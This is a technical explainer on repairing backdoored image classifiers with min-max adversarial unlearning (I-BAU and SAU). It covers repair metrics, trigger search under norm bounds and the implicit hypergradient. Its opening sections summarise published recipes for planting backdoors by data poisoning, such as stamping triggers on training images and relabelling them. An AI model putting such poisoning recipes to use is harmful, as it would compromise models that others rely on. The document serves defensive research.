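# Removing backdoors from trained models by min-max adversarial unlearning

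## Backdoored classifiers and how their repair is scored

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model during training. The model responds normally to ordinary inputs, but gives the answer the attacker chose whenever an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Min-max adversarial unlearning repairs such a model after training, using only a small set of trustworthy examples. The defender searches for the change to the input that most degrades the model's answers, retrains the model to withstand that change, and repeats. The two main methods covered here are implicit backdoor adversarial unlearning (I-BAU), introduced in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2021), and shared adversarial unlearning (SAU), introduced in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Both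 papers study image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes, so the examples below also use pictures.

### Planting a backdoor

The standard recipe comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, and it needs nothing more exotic than mislabelled training data. Take CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten numbered classes, of which class 8 is ships. Zeng and colleagues took its 50,000 training pictures, stamped a white square on 10,000 of them, and labelled the stamped pictures 8. Then they trained a network in the normal way on the mixture. In symbols, the stamped version of a picture $x$ is

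$$\hat{x} = x \odot (1-m) + p \odot m,$$

where $p$ is the pattern, $m$ is a mask equal to 1 where the square sits and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel.

To fit the 40,000 untouched pictures, the network has to learn to tell dogs from trucks. The 10,000 stamped pictures have only the square in common, so the network also learns to put pictures with the square in class 8. The trained model classified 84.94% of ordinary test pictures correctly and put 98.28% of stamped ones in class 8.

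Testing a model on clean data does not expose a backdoor. Gu and colleagues considered a customer who pays someone else to train a network and accepts it if it scores well on held-out images, which carry no trigger. On handwritten digits, their poisoned networks' error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than an honestly trained network's. They also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign, and their poisoned traffic-sign network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

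*BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark that runs many attacks and defences under common settings, separates attackers who can only tamper with training data from those who control the whole training process. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), Chen, Liu and colleagues needed only about 50 poisoned examples to plant a backdoor pattern in a face-recognition system with a success rate above 90%.

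### What the defender has to work with

I-BAU and SAU make nearly the same assumptions about the defender. The defender has the poisoned model, including its weights, and a clean set, which is a small collection of correctly labelled, untampered examples from the same kind of data. The defender does not have the poisoned training data and does not know the trigger or the target label, which is the class the attacker wants the model to assign to triggered inputs. There may be several triggers and several target labels.

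The clean set is too small for the defender to simply train an accurate new model from scratch. For CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues gave the defender 5,000 test images and scored the repaired model on the other 5,000. Wei and colleagues gave the defender 5% of the training data, or 2,500 images. The experimenters know these images are clean because they did the poisoning themselves. A real defender has to find examples the attacker never touched, and neither method helps with that. Detecting whether a model has a backdoor is a separate problem that neither method addresses, so the defender assumes the model may have one.

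The aim has two parts: the repaired model should do as well as before on ordinary inputs, and the trigger should stop working.

### The attacks

Attackers have developed triggers very different from the early white squares, mostly to evade human inspection or particular defences. These are the types that matter for judging I-BAU and SAU.

- A fixed patch, as in BadNets, is the same small pattern in the same place on every picture. The Trojan attack is a variant whose pattern the attacker tunes to excite chosen neurons in the network.
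- The Blended attack mixes a second image $k$, such as a Hello Kitty cartoon, faintly into the whole picture: $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$, with a small $\alpha$.
- Small-norm triggers are changes that the attacker optimises while keeping their size (their norm) low. Li, Xue and colleagues (2019), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization*, built them this way. Versions limit either the number of altered values ($\ell_0$) or the square root of the summed squared changes ($\ell_2$).
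- Low-frequency or "smooth" triggers avoid abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, designed them after finding that such jumps gave away the existing triggers, 98.5% of which a simple detector caught.
- Warping bends the picture slightly with one fixed, smooth displacement field and adds no new content. This is the WaNet attack, from Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*.
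- Sample-specific triggers differ from picture to picture. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020), Nguyen and Tran train a generator whose trigger for one picture fails on another. In SSBA, from Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, an encoder hides a short string in each picture as invisible noise.
- Clean-label attacks leave every label correct. SIG, from Barni, Kallas and Tondi in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019), adds faint sinusoidal stripes to pictures that already belong to the target class.
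- An all-to-all attack has no single target: the trigger moves class $i$ to class $i+1$, and the last class to the first.
- Several triggers can each have their own target. Zeng and colleagues test one model with seven triggers pointing at seven different classes.

Sample-specific triggers, such as those in Input-Aware and SSBA, vary from picture to picture, so there may be no single pattern that sends every picture to the target class. Many early defences tried to reconstruct such a pattern.

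### Four scores

Two numbers describe a backdoored model, and two more help judge a repair. Let $f$ be the classifier, $(x_i, y_i)$ the test images with their true classes, $N$ their number, $t$ the target label, and $g(x)$ the image $x$ with the trigger applied. $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise.

Clean accuracy (ACC) is the share of ordinary test pictures that the model gets right:

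$$\text{ACC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[f(x_i)=y_i].$$

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered pictures from other classes that the model assigns to the target label:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i\neq t}\mathbb{1}[f(g(x_i))=t]}{|\{i: y_i\neq t\}|}.$$

Recovered accuracy (R-ACC), which many papers call robust accuracy, is the share of the same triggered pictures that the model assigns to their true class:

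$$\text{R-ACC} = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i\neq t}\mathbb{1}[f(g(x_i))=y_i]}{|\{i: y_i\neq t\}|}.$$

ASR and R-ACC sum to at most 1. The remainder is the fraction of triggered images that the model assigns to neither the target class nor the correct one.

Leaving out pictures that truly belong to the target class can noticeably lower the ASR. If the target is class 8 (ship), a correct model puts a triggered ship in class 8, which is not a success for the attacker. Counting those pictures would give even a perfect model an ASR of 10% on a test set with ten equal classes. Wei and colleagues leave them out. Zeng and colleagues treat an ASR near 10% on CIFAR-10 as good enough, reasoning that random guessing would hit the target label that often. An ASR of 9% in one paper and 1% in another may therefore reflect repairs of similar quality.

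An all-to-all attack succeeds when the model classifies a triggered image of class $i$ as class $i+1$, which it can do only if it recognises class $i$. ASR is therefore limited to roughly the clean accuracy. In the all-to-all test by Zeng and colleagues, the poisoned model had an ACC of 86.38% and an ASR of 85.02%.

The defence effectiveness rating (DER) folds ASR and ACC into one figure. Zhu, Wei and colleagues proposed it in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023):

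$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0,\Delta\text{ASR}) - \max(0,\Delta\text{ACC}) + 1}{2},$$

where each $\Delta$ is the value before the repair minus the value after it. Suppose a repair lowers ASR from 99% to 5% and ACC from 92% to 89%. Then $\Delta\text{ASR}=0.94$, $\Delta\text{ACC}=0.03$, and

$$\text{DER} = \frac{0.94-0.03+1}{2} = 0.955.$$

Papers usually print this as 95.5.

DER runs from 0 to 1, but a defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, so anything near 0.5 is a failure. The maximum score also depends on the attack. One all-to-all backdoor in the experiments of Zhu and colleagues started at an ASR of 74.42%, so its DER could not exceed 0.872 however good the repair. Averages over different attacks therefore combine scores with different maximums. A high score can also be given to a model whose backdoor still works. If ASR falls from 99% to 19% with no loss of accuracy, DER is 0.90, but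 the trigger still works on nearly one picture in five.

The most serious gap in DER is that it leaves out R-ACC. Against the Input-Aware attack on CIFAR-10, Wei and colleagues report a DER of 99.11 for fine-pruning, an older defence that removes neurons which clean pictures leave inactive, and 98.75 for Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a trigger and retrains against it. But the model repaired by fine-pruning put only 44.54% of triggered pictures in their true class, against 90.87% for Neural Cleanse. After fine-pruning, the attacker could no longer control the answer, but the model still misclassified more than half of the triggered pictures. *BackdoorBench* includes a companion score, the robust improvement rate, which replaces the fall in ASR in the DER formula with the rise in R-ACC. By that measure fine-pruning scores about 0.71 and Neural Cleanse about 0.95. It is therefore better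 to compare repairs on both DER and R-ACC.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

I-BAU and SAU borrow their methods from a neighbouring field that does not study backdoors and starts from how a network learns.

A classifier with weights $\theta$ assigns a picture $x$ a probability for each class and predicts the most probable one. Training usually measures how wrong a prediction is with the cross-entropy loss, $L = -\log p_y(x;\theta)$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to the true class $y$. The loss is close to 0 when that probability is close to 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

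The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, written $\nabla_\theta L$, is a list with one entry per weight. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\nabla_\theta L$, where $\beta$ sets the step size. Training repeats this many thousands of times.

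The same calculation works on the picture. With the weights fixed, $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel, the direction that makes the model's answer worse. Nudging every pixel that way can often produce an adversarial example, a picture that looks unchanged to a person but that the model misclassifies. Gu and colleagues describe such inputs as bugs in benign models, whereas an attacker puts a backdoor in deliberately.

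Projected gradient descent is the standard way to search for these changes. Let $\varepsilon$ be the change to the picture and $\rho$ the most by which any pixel may move. Starting from zero or from a small random change, each round computes

$$\varepsilon \leftarrow \Pi_\rho\big(\varepsilon + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x+\varepsilon, y;\theta))\big).$$

The sign keeps only the direction of the gradient for each pixel, $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi_\rho$ pulls back any pixel that exceeds the limit. For example, a pixel might start at 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a limit of 0.2 and a step size of 0.1. If the gradient stays positive, the pixel moves to 0.60 and then 0.70. A third step would take it to 0.80, so the projection returns it to 0.70. Although the method is called projected gradient descent, it moves up the gradient here because it is looking for a higher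 loss. With only one step, it becomes an older technique, the fast gradient sign method.

In adversarial training, the trainer generates adversarial versions of the training pictures, updates the weights so that the model classifies them correctly, and repeats both steps with the updated model. This nests a maximisation of the loss over changes to the input inside a minimisation of the loss over the weights. Adversarial training makes models harder to fool but usually lowers their clean accuracy somewhat.

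A defender might want this because ordinary retraining on the clean set can leave most of the backdoor in place. A poisoned model already gets nearly all the clean pictures right, so its loss on them is close to zero, the gradients are tiny and the weights hardly move. When Zhu and colleagues retrained a model with a Blended backdoor on clean pictures for 100 passes, ASR fell only from 97.71% to 82.22%. Adversarial changes raise the loss, so the weights move more. A trigger is itself a change to the input that makes the model wrong on almost every picture, so a search for damaging changes may find the trigger, or something that works like it, even though the defender has no description of it.

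Ordinary adversarial training does not quite fit backdoors, however, because it tailors a separate change to each picture, while a trigger such as a white square works on all of them. A universal perturbation, one change added unaltered to every picture, is closer to such a trigger. I-BAU searches for a universal perturbation. SAU keeps a separate change for each picture and uses the poisoned model to pick out the changes likely to matter for the backdoor.

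## Setting up the min-max problem and its perturbation set

I-BAU's search for a universal perturbation and its retraining of the model fit into one formula. Let $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$ be the clean set, $f_\theta$ the model with weights $\theta$, and $\delta$ a universal perturbation. Zeng and colleagues look for the weights

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le C}\ H(\delta,\theta), \qquad H(\delta,\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big),$$

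where $L$ is the cross-entropy loss and $C$ is the norm bound. With the weights fixed, the inner loop looks for the single $\delta$ that gives the highest average loss $H$ on the clean set. The outer loop then changes the weights to bring that highest value down. The perturbation set is the collection of changes that the inner loop may consider. Here it holds every $\delta$ whose $\ell_2$ norm is at most $C$.

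Although the formula has no separate term for accuracy on clean images, $\delta=0$ is always in the perturbation set, so the maximum is never lower than the loss on those images. A model that brings the maximum close to zero therefore classifies the clean images correctly, with or without any perturbation from the set.

### One perturbation and the true label

The inner loop adds the same $\delta$ to every picture, just as a backdoor attack adds a fixed trigger. This also makes the problem easier for the model than ordinary adversarial training, which perturbs each picture separately. Separate perturbations could all equal the shared $\delta$, so the average of the separate worst-case losses is at least as high as the worst average loss under a shared perturbation.

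An attacker looking for a trigger would minimise the loss on the target label. The defender does not know that label, so the inner loop instead maximises the loss on the true label, and any misclassification counts. The defender therefore does not have to guess how many target classes there are, and the same formula covers an all-to-all attack.

However, perturbations other than triggers can also fool a model on many pictures. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) computed one for each of six standard image classifiers that had no planted backdoor. No pixel value changed by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, yet the perturbations changed the predicted class of 78% to 94% of unseen pictures, depending on the classifier. The inner loop may therefore return an ordinary weakness of the model instead of the trigger, and some of the retraining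 then goes into fixing that weakness. The same experiments also suggest that an untargeted search can find a target without being given one, since most of the fooled pictures in the network examined this way were assigned to a few classes.

### A two-feature example

A model with only two input features shows the whole procedure. Its score is

$$s = x_1 + 10\cdot\max(0,x_2),$$

and a positive score means the target class. The feature $x_1$ carries the real content of the picture. The second term is the backdoor, which stays silent until $x_2$ rises above 0. The clean set has two images: A at $(1,0)$, which belongs to the target class, and B at $(-1,0)$, which does not. Their scores are $1$ and $-1$, so the model classifies both correctly. The attacker's trigger adds 1 to $x_2$, which lifts B's score to 9 and puts it in the target class.

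Retraining on the clean images cannot repair this model. Both images have $x_2=0$, so the coefficient 10 does not affect the clean loss, and the gradient of that loss with respect to the coefficient is zero.

Now let the inner loop add a shared $\delta=(d_1,d_2)$ with norm at most 1. Both scores rise by the same amount, $u=d_1+10\max(0,d_2)$. With the two-class form of the cross-entropy loss, the average is

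$$H=\tfrac12\Big[\log\big(1+e^{-(1+u)}\big)+\log\big(1+e^{\,u-1}\big)\Big].$$

This is lowest at $u=0$ and rises equally in both directions, so the worst perturbation is the one that makes $u$ largest in size. The lowest reachable value is $u=-1$, at $\delta=(-1,0)$. The highest is $u=\sqrt{101}\approx10.05$, at

$$\delta^*=\frac{(1,10)}{\sqrt{101}}\approx(0.10,\,0.995).$$

The inner loop has found a perturbation very close to the trigger $(0,1)$ without any information about it. The average loss rises from 0.31 to 4.53. B's score rises to 9.05, which flips it to the target class, and the same would happen to any other non-target image at that point. A's score also rises, but A was already in the target class, so its loss falls almost to zero.

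The outer loop holds $\delta^*$ fixed and takes a gradient step on the weights. The gradient is $0.50$ for the coefficient of the backdoor term and $-0.45$ for the coefficient of $x_1$. With a step size of 1, the backdoor coefficient falls from 10 to 9.50, and the coefficient of $x_1$ rises from 1 to 1.45. After thirteen rounds, each with a new search for $\delta^*$, the backdoor coefficient is 4.40 and the coefficient of $x_1$ is 4.74. With the trigger, B now scores $-4.74+4.40=-0.34$, so it stays in its own class. The clean images score $\pm4.74$.

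The example also shows how the inner loop can fail. If the search starts with $x_2$ slightly below 0, the backdoor term contributes nothing to the gradient. The search then climbs to a point near $(1,0)$ or $(-1,0)$, where the loss is only 0.41, and the outer loop does not remove the backdoor. Real networks have far more directions to climb in, but their loss also has many local peaks, and a gradient search may stop at one unrelated to the trigger.

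### Trigger synthesis as the separated case

*Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, solves the same two problems one after the other. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign pictures from all other classes to that class. An optimiser adjusts a pattern and a mask, which controls how strongly the pattern replaces each pixel, until the patch works and covers as little of the picture as possible. This gives one candidate patch per class. If one is much smaller than the others, the method treats it as a reconstructed trigger and its class as the target label. The defender can then retrain the model to ignore that patch.

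Zeng and colleagues describe this as a special case of the min-max formula that ignores the dependence between the inner and outer problems. The search runs once, on the poisoned model, and the patch stays fixed while the weights change. In the two-feature example, the worst perturbation moves during the repair, from $(0.10, 0.995)$ at the start to $(0.73, 0.68)$ after thirteen rounds. A defender who kept training against the first perturbation would miss this change. A fixed patch may do no harm if there is a single backdoor and the reconstruction is good. It matters more if the reconstructed patch differs from the real trigger, because retraining can then stop the model from responding to the patch but leave the trigger working.

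Choosing an outlier also assumes that most classes are not targets. Wang and colleagues defend this by arguing that an attacker who plants many backdoors in one model risks detection. The assumption fails for all-to-all attacks, in which every class is a target and none stands out. In experiments by Zeng and colleagues, Neural Cleanse lowered the ASR of such an attack only from 85.02% to 82.88%.

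Separating the problems has an advantage over the min-max formula, because Neural Cleanse reports whether the model seems to have a backdoor, which class it targets and roughly what the trigger looks like. The inner loop of I-BAU always returns some damaging perturbation, even for a clean model, so its output is not evidence of a backdoor.

### Why off-the-shelf universal perturbations give erratic repairs

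The obvious way to solve the two problems together is to alternate between existing methods for each. The defender computes a universal perturbation with the algorithm from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, updates the weights against it as in adversarial training, and repeats. Zeng and colleagues plotted 20 runs of this method on a CIFAR-10 model with a BadNets backdoor. The ASR varied widely between runs and fell slowly and unevenly within each one. In the same setting, I-BAU brought the ASR down after one round and ended with slightly higher clean accuracy.

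Part of the trouble comes from how the borrowed algorithm builds its perturbation $v$. It starts from $v=0$ and goes through the images one by one. If the current $v$ does not change the model's prediction on an image, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that would, adds it to $v$, and shrinks $v$ if it exceeds the norm bound. It repeats these passes until $v$ changes the prediction on a large enough share of the images. Each addition is computed for a single image, so a later one can undo an earlier one.

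This happens in the two-feature example. Suppose B comes first. The smallest change that moves B into the target class is about $(0.01, 0.10)$, which points almost straight along the trigger. A comes next and now scores 2, and the smallest change that moves it out of the target class is $(-1.01,-0.10)$. The two changes sum to $(-1,0)$, which has no component along the trigger, so a weight update against this perturbation leaves the backdoor coefficient unchanged.

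If A comes first, the pass ends at about $(-0.98, 0.20)$ instead. The gradient on the backdoor coefficient is then 0.04, roughly a thirteenth of its value at the true maximum. More passes do not help, because $v$ alternates between the same two points. The algorithm is designed to change the answer on both images, which no shared perturbation can do here. Maximising the average loss avoids the problem, since the large rise in B's loss outweighs the small fall in A's.

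In this example, the order of the images determines whether the repair progresses slowly or not at all. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues saw a similar dependence on order in a real network. They shuffled the images five times and got five perturbations in nearly unrelated directions. The normalised inner product of any two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, never exceeded 0.1.

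They also tested how much retraining against such perturbations helps. They added perturbations from a pool of ten to a random half of the training pictures and trained an image classifier for five more passes over the data. A newly computed universal perturbation still fooled the network on 76.2% of pictures, down from 93.7% before retraining. This network had no backdoor, so the result is not direct evidence about ASR. But it suggests that training against a fixed pool leaves the network vulnerable to most other damaging directions, and that the defender needs a new search after each change to the weights.

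Adversarial training also has a weakness in its outer update, where it computes the gradient for the weights as if the perturbation were a constant. Danskin's theorem, a result about the gradients of maxima, justifies this when the perturbation is an exact maximiser. Zeng and colleagues point out that a search stopped after a limited number of steps does not find one. They also say the theorem requires convexity, which neural networks lack. I-BAU therefore uses the implicit hypergradient, which accounts for how the perturbation would shift as the weights change. Since I-BAU replaces both the inner search and the outer gradient, the 20-run comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from each.

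### Choosing the norm bound

The defender has to choose $C$ before the repair starts, and there is a simple reason to make it large. Suppose the trigger is one fixed change $\Delta$ added to every picture, and $\Delta$ lies inside the perturbation set. Then the worst perturbation in the set must fool at least as large a share of non-target pictures as $\Delta$ sends to the target label. Wei and colleagues state formally that the worst error rate any shared perturbation in the set can cause is an upper bound on ASR, so reducing that error rate lowers the limit on ASR. If $\Delta$ lies outside the set, the guarantee no longer holds.

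Zeng and colleagues tested different $\ell_2$ bounds on the perturbation using GTSRB, a collection of German traffic-sign photographs, and the Trojan watermark trigger. The trigger's $\ell_2$ norm was 8.739, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. They tried bounds of 0.5, 5, 10 and 20, and also no $\ell_2$ limit, where the perturbation only had to stay within the 0-to-1 pixel range. They averaged each result over five runs. The bounds above 8.739 gave a low ASR with little effect on clean accuracy, and the search reconstructed the trigger more accurately as the bound grew. They advise defenders to choose a large bound, and use 10 for their main experiments.

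This is weak evidence that a large bound does no harm. It covers one trigger on one dataset, GTSRB, where by their own account retraining hardly changes accuracy, though it does on CIFAR-10. Any loss of accuracy from a large bound would therefore be hardest to see on GTSRB. They also ran I-BAU on CIFAR-10 without an $\ell_2$ limit against the WaNet warping attack. The ASR fell from 99.62% to 10.80% and clean accuracy from 94.36% to 92.86%. That is a modest loss of accuracy, but they did not run a smaller bound for comparison.

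An $\ell_2$ bound also has a different effect at different resolutions. A 32×32 colour image has $32\times32\times3=3{,}072$ values, and a 224×224 one has 150,528. If the inner loop uses the full bound $C$ and spreads the change evenly over an image's $n$ values, each value changes by $C/\sqrt{n}$.

| $\ell_2$ bound | Change per value, 32×32 | Change per value, 224×224 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
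| 5 | 0.090 | 0.013 |
| 8.739 (Trojan watermark) | 0.158 | 0.023 |
| 10 (I-BAU's main setting) | 0.180 | 0.026 |
| 20 | 0.361 | 0.052 |

A bound of 10 allows every value in a 32×32 picture to change by 18% of the full range, but every value in a 224×224 picture by less than 3%. To allow the same change per value, the bound has to grow in proportion to the side of the picture, so a bound of 10 at 32×32 becomes 70 at 224×224. A defender who uses the value 10 from the CIFAR-10 experiments on larger photographs is searching a much narrower range of changes.

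The inner loop can also concentrate the perturbation on a few pixels instead of spreading it over the image. A bound of 10 is enough to turn 100 colour values, or about 33 pixels, from black to white. A 5×5 white square on a black background has a norm of $\sqrt{75}\approx8.7$, which is within the bound, but a 6×6 square exceeds it with a norm of about 10.4.

### When the trigger lies outside the set

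SAU limits its picture-by-picture search with a different norm, the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single value. Wei and colleagues cap it at 0.2. With this limit, SAU repaired a CIFAR-10 model with a WaNet backdoor, lowering ASR from 89.73% to 1.02%, but it failed against the same attack on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Warping shifts the edges of objects slightly, so a dark pixel next to an edge can become a light one, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm can be large even when the picture looks almost the same. The WaNet trigger's average $\ell_\infty$ norm was 0.172 on CIFAR-10 but 0.348 on Tiny ImageNet. Wei and colleagues attribute the failure to the trigger exceeding the limit, and see this as a weakness of I-BAU as well.

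The poisoned model could be repaired. Neural Cleanse, which sets no fixed limit on how far it may change a pixel, lowered the attack success rate from 99.49% to 0.23% in the same experiments, and the model then classified 51.63% of triggered images correctly.

The mismatch is a plausible but incomplete explanation, because SAU often succeeds when the trigger lies outside the set. A white block in the corner changes every pixel darker than 0.8 by more than 0.2, yet SAU cut the ASR of BadNets to 0.53% on Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, Wei and colleagues also halved the limit to 0.1 and halved the step size of the search. This put WaNet's average norm of 0.172 over the limit, but ASR still fell to 3.12%. The narrower search gave that model a clean accuracy of 86.22%, lower than the 91.26% with the limit of 0.2. Their tests of other limits use only CIFAR-10, so they do not show whether a limit above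 0.348 would have made the Tiny ImageNet repair succeed.

The two-feature example suggests why a small perturbation set can be enough. The attacker's trigger has a norm of 1, but a perturbation of norm 0.1 in nearly the same direction already flips B. Attackers usually make triggers stronger than necessary so that they work reliably. A search with a bound of 0.1 would therefore find the backdoor, while one with a bound of 0.05 would leave B's score at $-0.5$ and barely move the backdoor coefficient. The inner loop only has to find a perturbation that exploits the same weakness as the trigger, which need not be the full trigger.

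Some triggers, such as a change in the style of the image, do not fit this description. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) note in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that methods which search for a static pixel pattern fail to detect them. Restyling changes almost every pixel, by amounts that depend on the image. A norm bound wide enough to contain such changes would also contain many changes that turn one object into another.

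Because of that last possibility, a large bound can harm the model. In the two-feature example, raising the bound from 1 to 2 allows the perturbation $(2,0)$, which moves B to $(1,0)$, where the clean image A sits. The formula then requires the model to keep B out of the target class at the same point where A belongs in it. No choice of weights can satisfy both requirements, so the retraining damages the model's ability to tell the classes apart.

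Experiments on real networks support this, at least when each picture has its own perturbation. Wei and colleagues ran ordinary adversarial training with the 0.2 limit on Tiny ImageNet models. Clean accuracy fell from 56.23% to 46.66% for the BadNets model and from 56.03% to 46.39% for the Blended model. They note that 0.2 is much larger than the limits researchers use to train models to resist adversarial examples, and that they chose it so that the set would include triggers. SAU kept accuracy at 50.60% and 51.47%, respectively, on the same attacks by retraining only against perturbations that also fool the poisoned model. A shared perturbation is less demanding because one change can rarely turn every picture into a convincing member of another class, so I-BAU should tolerate a larger bound.

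As a working rule, the perturbation set should be large enough to contain the largest trigger the defender wants to cover, measured in the same norm and at the same resolution. Because the trigger is unknown, the defender has to use clean accuracy to limit the size of the set. They can hold back part of the clean data, raise the bound in steps, and stop when accuracy on the held-back images drops more than is acceptable for the application. For I-BAU on 32×32 images, 10 is a reasonable starting bound. For SAU, the WaNet result is a reason to try bounds above 0.2 on larger or more detailed images, though some loss of accuracy should be expected.

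## Running I-BAU and computing the implicit hypergradient

The defender first chooses the norm bound $C$, the number of rounds, the number $T$ of search steps in each round, and two step sizes, $\alpha$ for the perturbation and $\beta$ for the weights. Algorithm 1 of Zeng and colleagues then starts from the poisoned model's weights, $\theta_1$, and the clean set. Round $i$ goes as follows.

1. Set $\delta$ to zero, so that the search starts from the unaltered clean images.
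2. Take $T$ steps up the average loss, $\delta\leftarrow\delta+\alpha\nabla_\delta H(\delta,\theta_i)$, and scale $\delta$ back to length $C$ if it grows longer than that.
3. Use an iterative solver to estimate how $\delta$ would shift if the weights changed slightly.
4. Add the effect of that shift to the ordinary weight gradient. The sum is the implicit hypergradient, $\tilde\nabla\psi(\theta_i)$.
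5. Update the weights: $\theta_{i+1}=\theta_i-\beta\tilde\nabla\psi(\theta_i)$.

The weights after the last round are the repaired model. I-BAU would be ordinary adversarial training with one shared perturbation if it did not estimate how that perturbation shifts as the weights change.

### The direct gradient and the indirect term

Let $\delta(\theta)$ be the perturbation at which the inner loop stops when the weights are $\theta$. The outer loop lowers $\psi(\theta)=H(\delta(\theta),\theta)$, in which the weights appear twice. They affect the loss on a given perturbed picture, and they also affect which perturbation the search finds. The chain rule adds up the two effects:

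$$\nabla\psi(\theta)=\underbrace{\nabla_\theta H(\delta,\theta)}_{\text{direct gradient}}+\underbrace{(\nabla\delta(\theta))^\top\,\nabla_\delta H(\delta,\theta)}_{\text{indirect term}}.$$

The direct gradient treats $\delta$ as a constant, and ordinary backpropagation computes it. The same pass can also compute $\nabla_\delta H$, the gradient with respect to the perturbation. The response Jacobian, $\nabla\delta(\theta)$, is the hard part, with one row for each input value and one column for each weight. Zeng and colleagues use a ResNet-18 with 11,689,512 weights in one experiment. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, that network's response Jacobian would have about 36 billion entries.

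The implicit function theorem gives a formula for this matrix without following the search step by step. Suppose the search always ends at a stationary point, where the loss has zero slope in every direction of $\delta$:

$$\nabla_\delta H(\delta(\theta),\theta)=0.$$

This holds for every $\theta$ near the current weights, so the derivative of the left side with respect to $\theta$ is also zero:

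$$\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}H\;\nabla\delta(\theta)+\nabla^2_{\delta\theta}H=0.$$

Here $\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to $\delta$, and $\nabla^2_{\delta\theta}H$ holds the mixed second derivatives. If the Hessian has an inverse, then

$$\nabla\delta(\theta)=-\big(\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}H\big)^{-1}\nabla^2_{\delta\theta}H.$$

The formula for the response Jacobian is exact only at a stationary point, where $\nabla_\delta H$ is zero and the indirect term is therefore zero whatever the Jacobian is. I-BAU uses the formula at points where the search has stopped early and $\nabla_\delta H$ is not zero. Zeng and colleagues defend this by analogy with second-order optimisation methods, which tolerate an inaccurate Hessian. The analogy is loose because those methods use the Hessian to rescale a correct gradient, and the result still points downhill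 as long as the approximate Hessian is positive definite. In I-BAU the approximation is part of the gradient itself, so an error can turn the gradient in the wrong direction.

Substituting the formula into the chain rule gives a better reason for using it:

$$\tilde\nabla\psi=\nabla_\theta H+\big(\nabla^2_{\delta\theta}H\big)^\top s,\qquad s=-\big(\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}H\big)^{-1}\nabla_\delta H.$$

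The vector $s$ is a Newton step, which would take $\delta$ to the stationary point if the loss were exactly quadratic in $\delta$. The added term is the first-order change in the direct gradient when $\delta$ moves by $s$. The hypergradient therefore estimates the direct gradient at $\delta+s$, where the search would have ended if it had continued.

### Solving for the correction without a matrix

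The solver never builds the Hessian. It only needs the product of the Hessian with a vector $v$, which automatic differentiation computes as

$$\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}H\,v=\nabla_\delta\big(\nabla_\delta H\cdot v\big).$$

The program computes the gradient of $H$ with respect to the perturbation, takes its dot product with $v$, and differentiates the resulting scalar with respect to the perturbation again. Differentiating this scalar with respect to the weights instead gives $(\nabla^2_{\delta\theta}H)^\top v$, so one such pass at the end turns $s$ into the correction.

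Zeng and colleagues name two suitable solvers, the fixed-point method and the conjugate gradient method. The fixed-point method starts from $s_0=0$ and repeats

$$s_{k+1}=s_k+\alpha\big(\nabla_\delta H+\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}H\,s_k\big).$$

When $s$ stops changing, the expression in brackets is zero, so $s$ satisfies the equation for the Newton step. The recursion is also gradient ascent on a quadratic approximation of the loss around $\delta$. Five solver iterations therefore amount to five more search steps on this approximation, with no norm bound.

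The conjugate gradient method also uses one Hessian-vector product per iteration, but it chooses its directions so that, in exact arithmetic, it finishes in at most as many iterations as $\delta$ has entries. *On the Iteration Complexity of Hypergradient Computation* (Grazzi, Franceschi and colleagues, 2020) compared these methods with differentiating through every step of the inner loop, and conjugate gradient performed best. Both solvers need only the last perturbation, whereas differentiating through the steps usually requires storing all of them. The survey *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) suggests that starting the solver from the previous round's answer may speed it up.

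These comparisons assume that the loss in the inner maximisation curves downwards in every direction around $\delta$, which both solvers need. If the loss curves upwards in some direction with curvature $\mu$, each fixed-point iteration multiplies the error in that direction by $1+\alpha\mu$, so more iterations make the answer worse.

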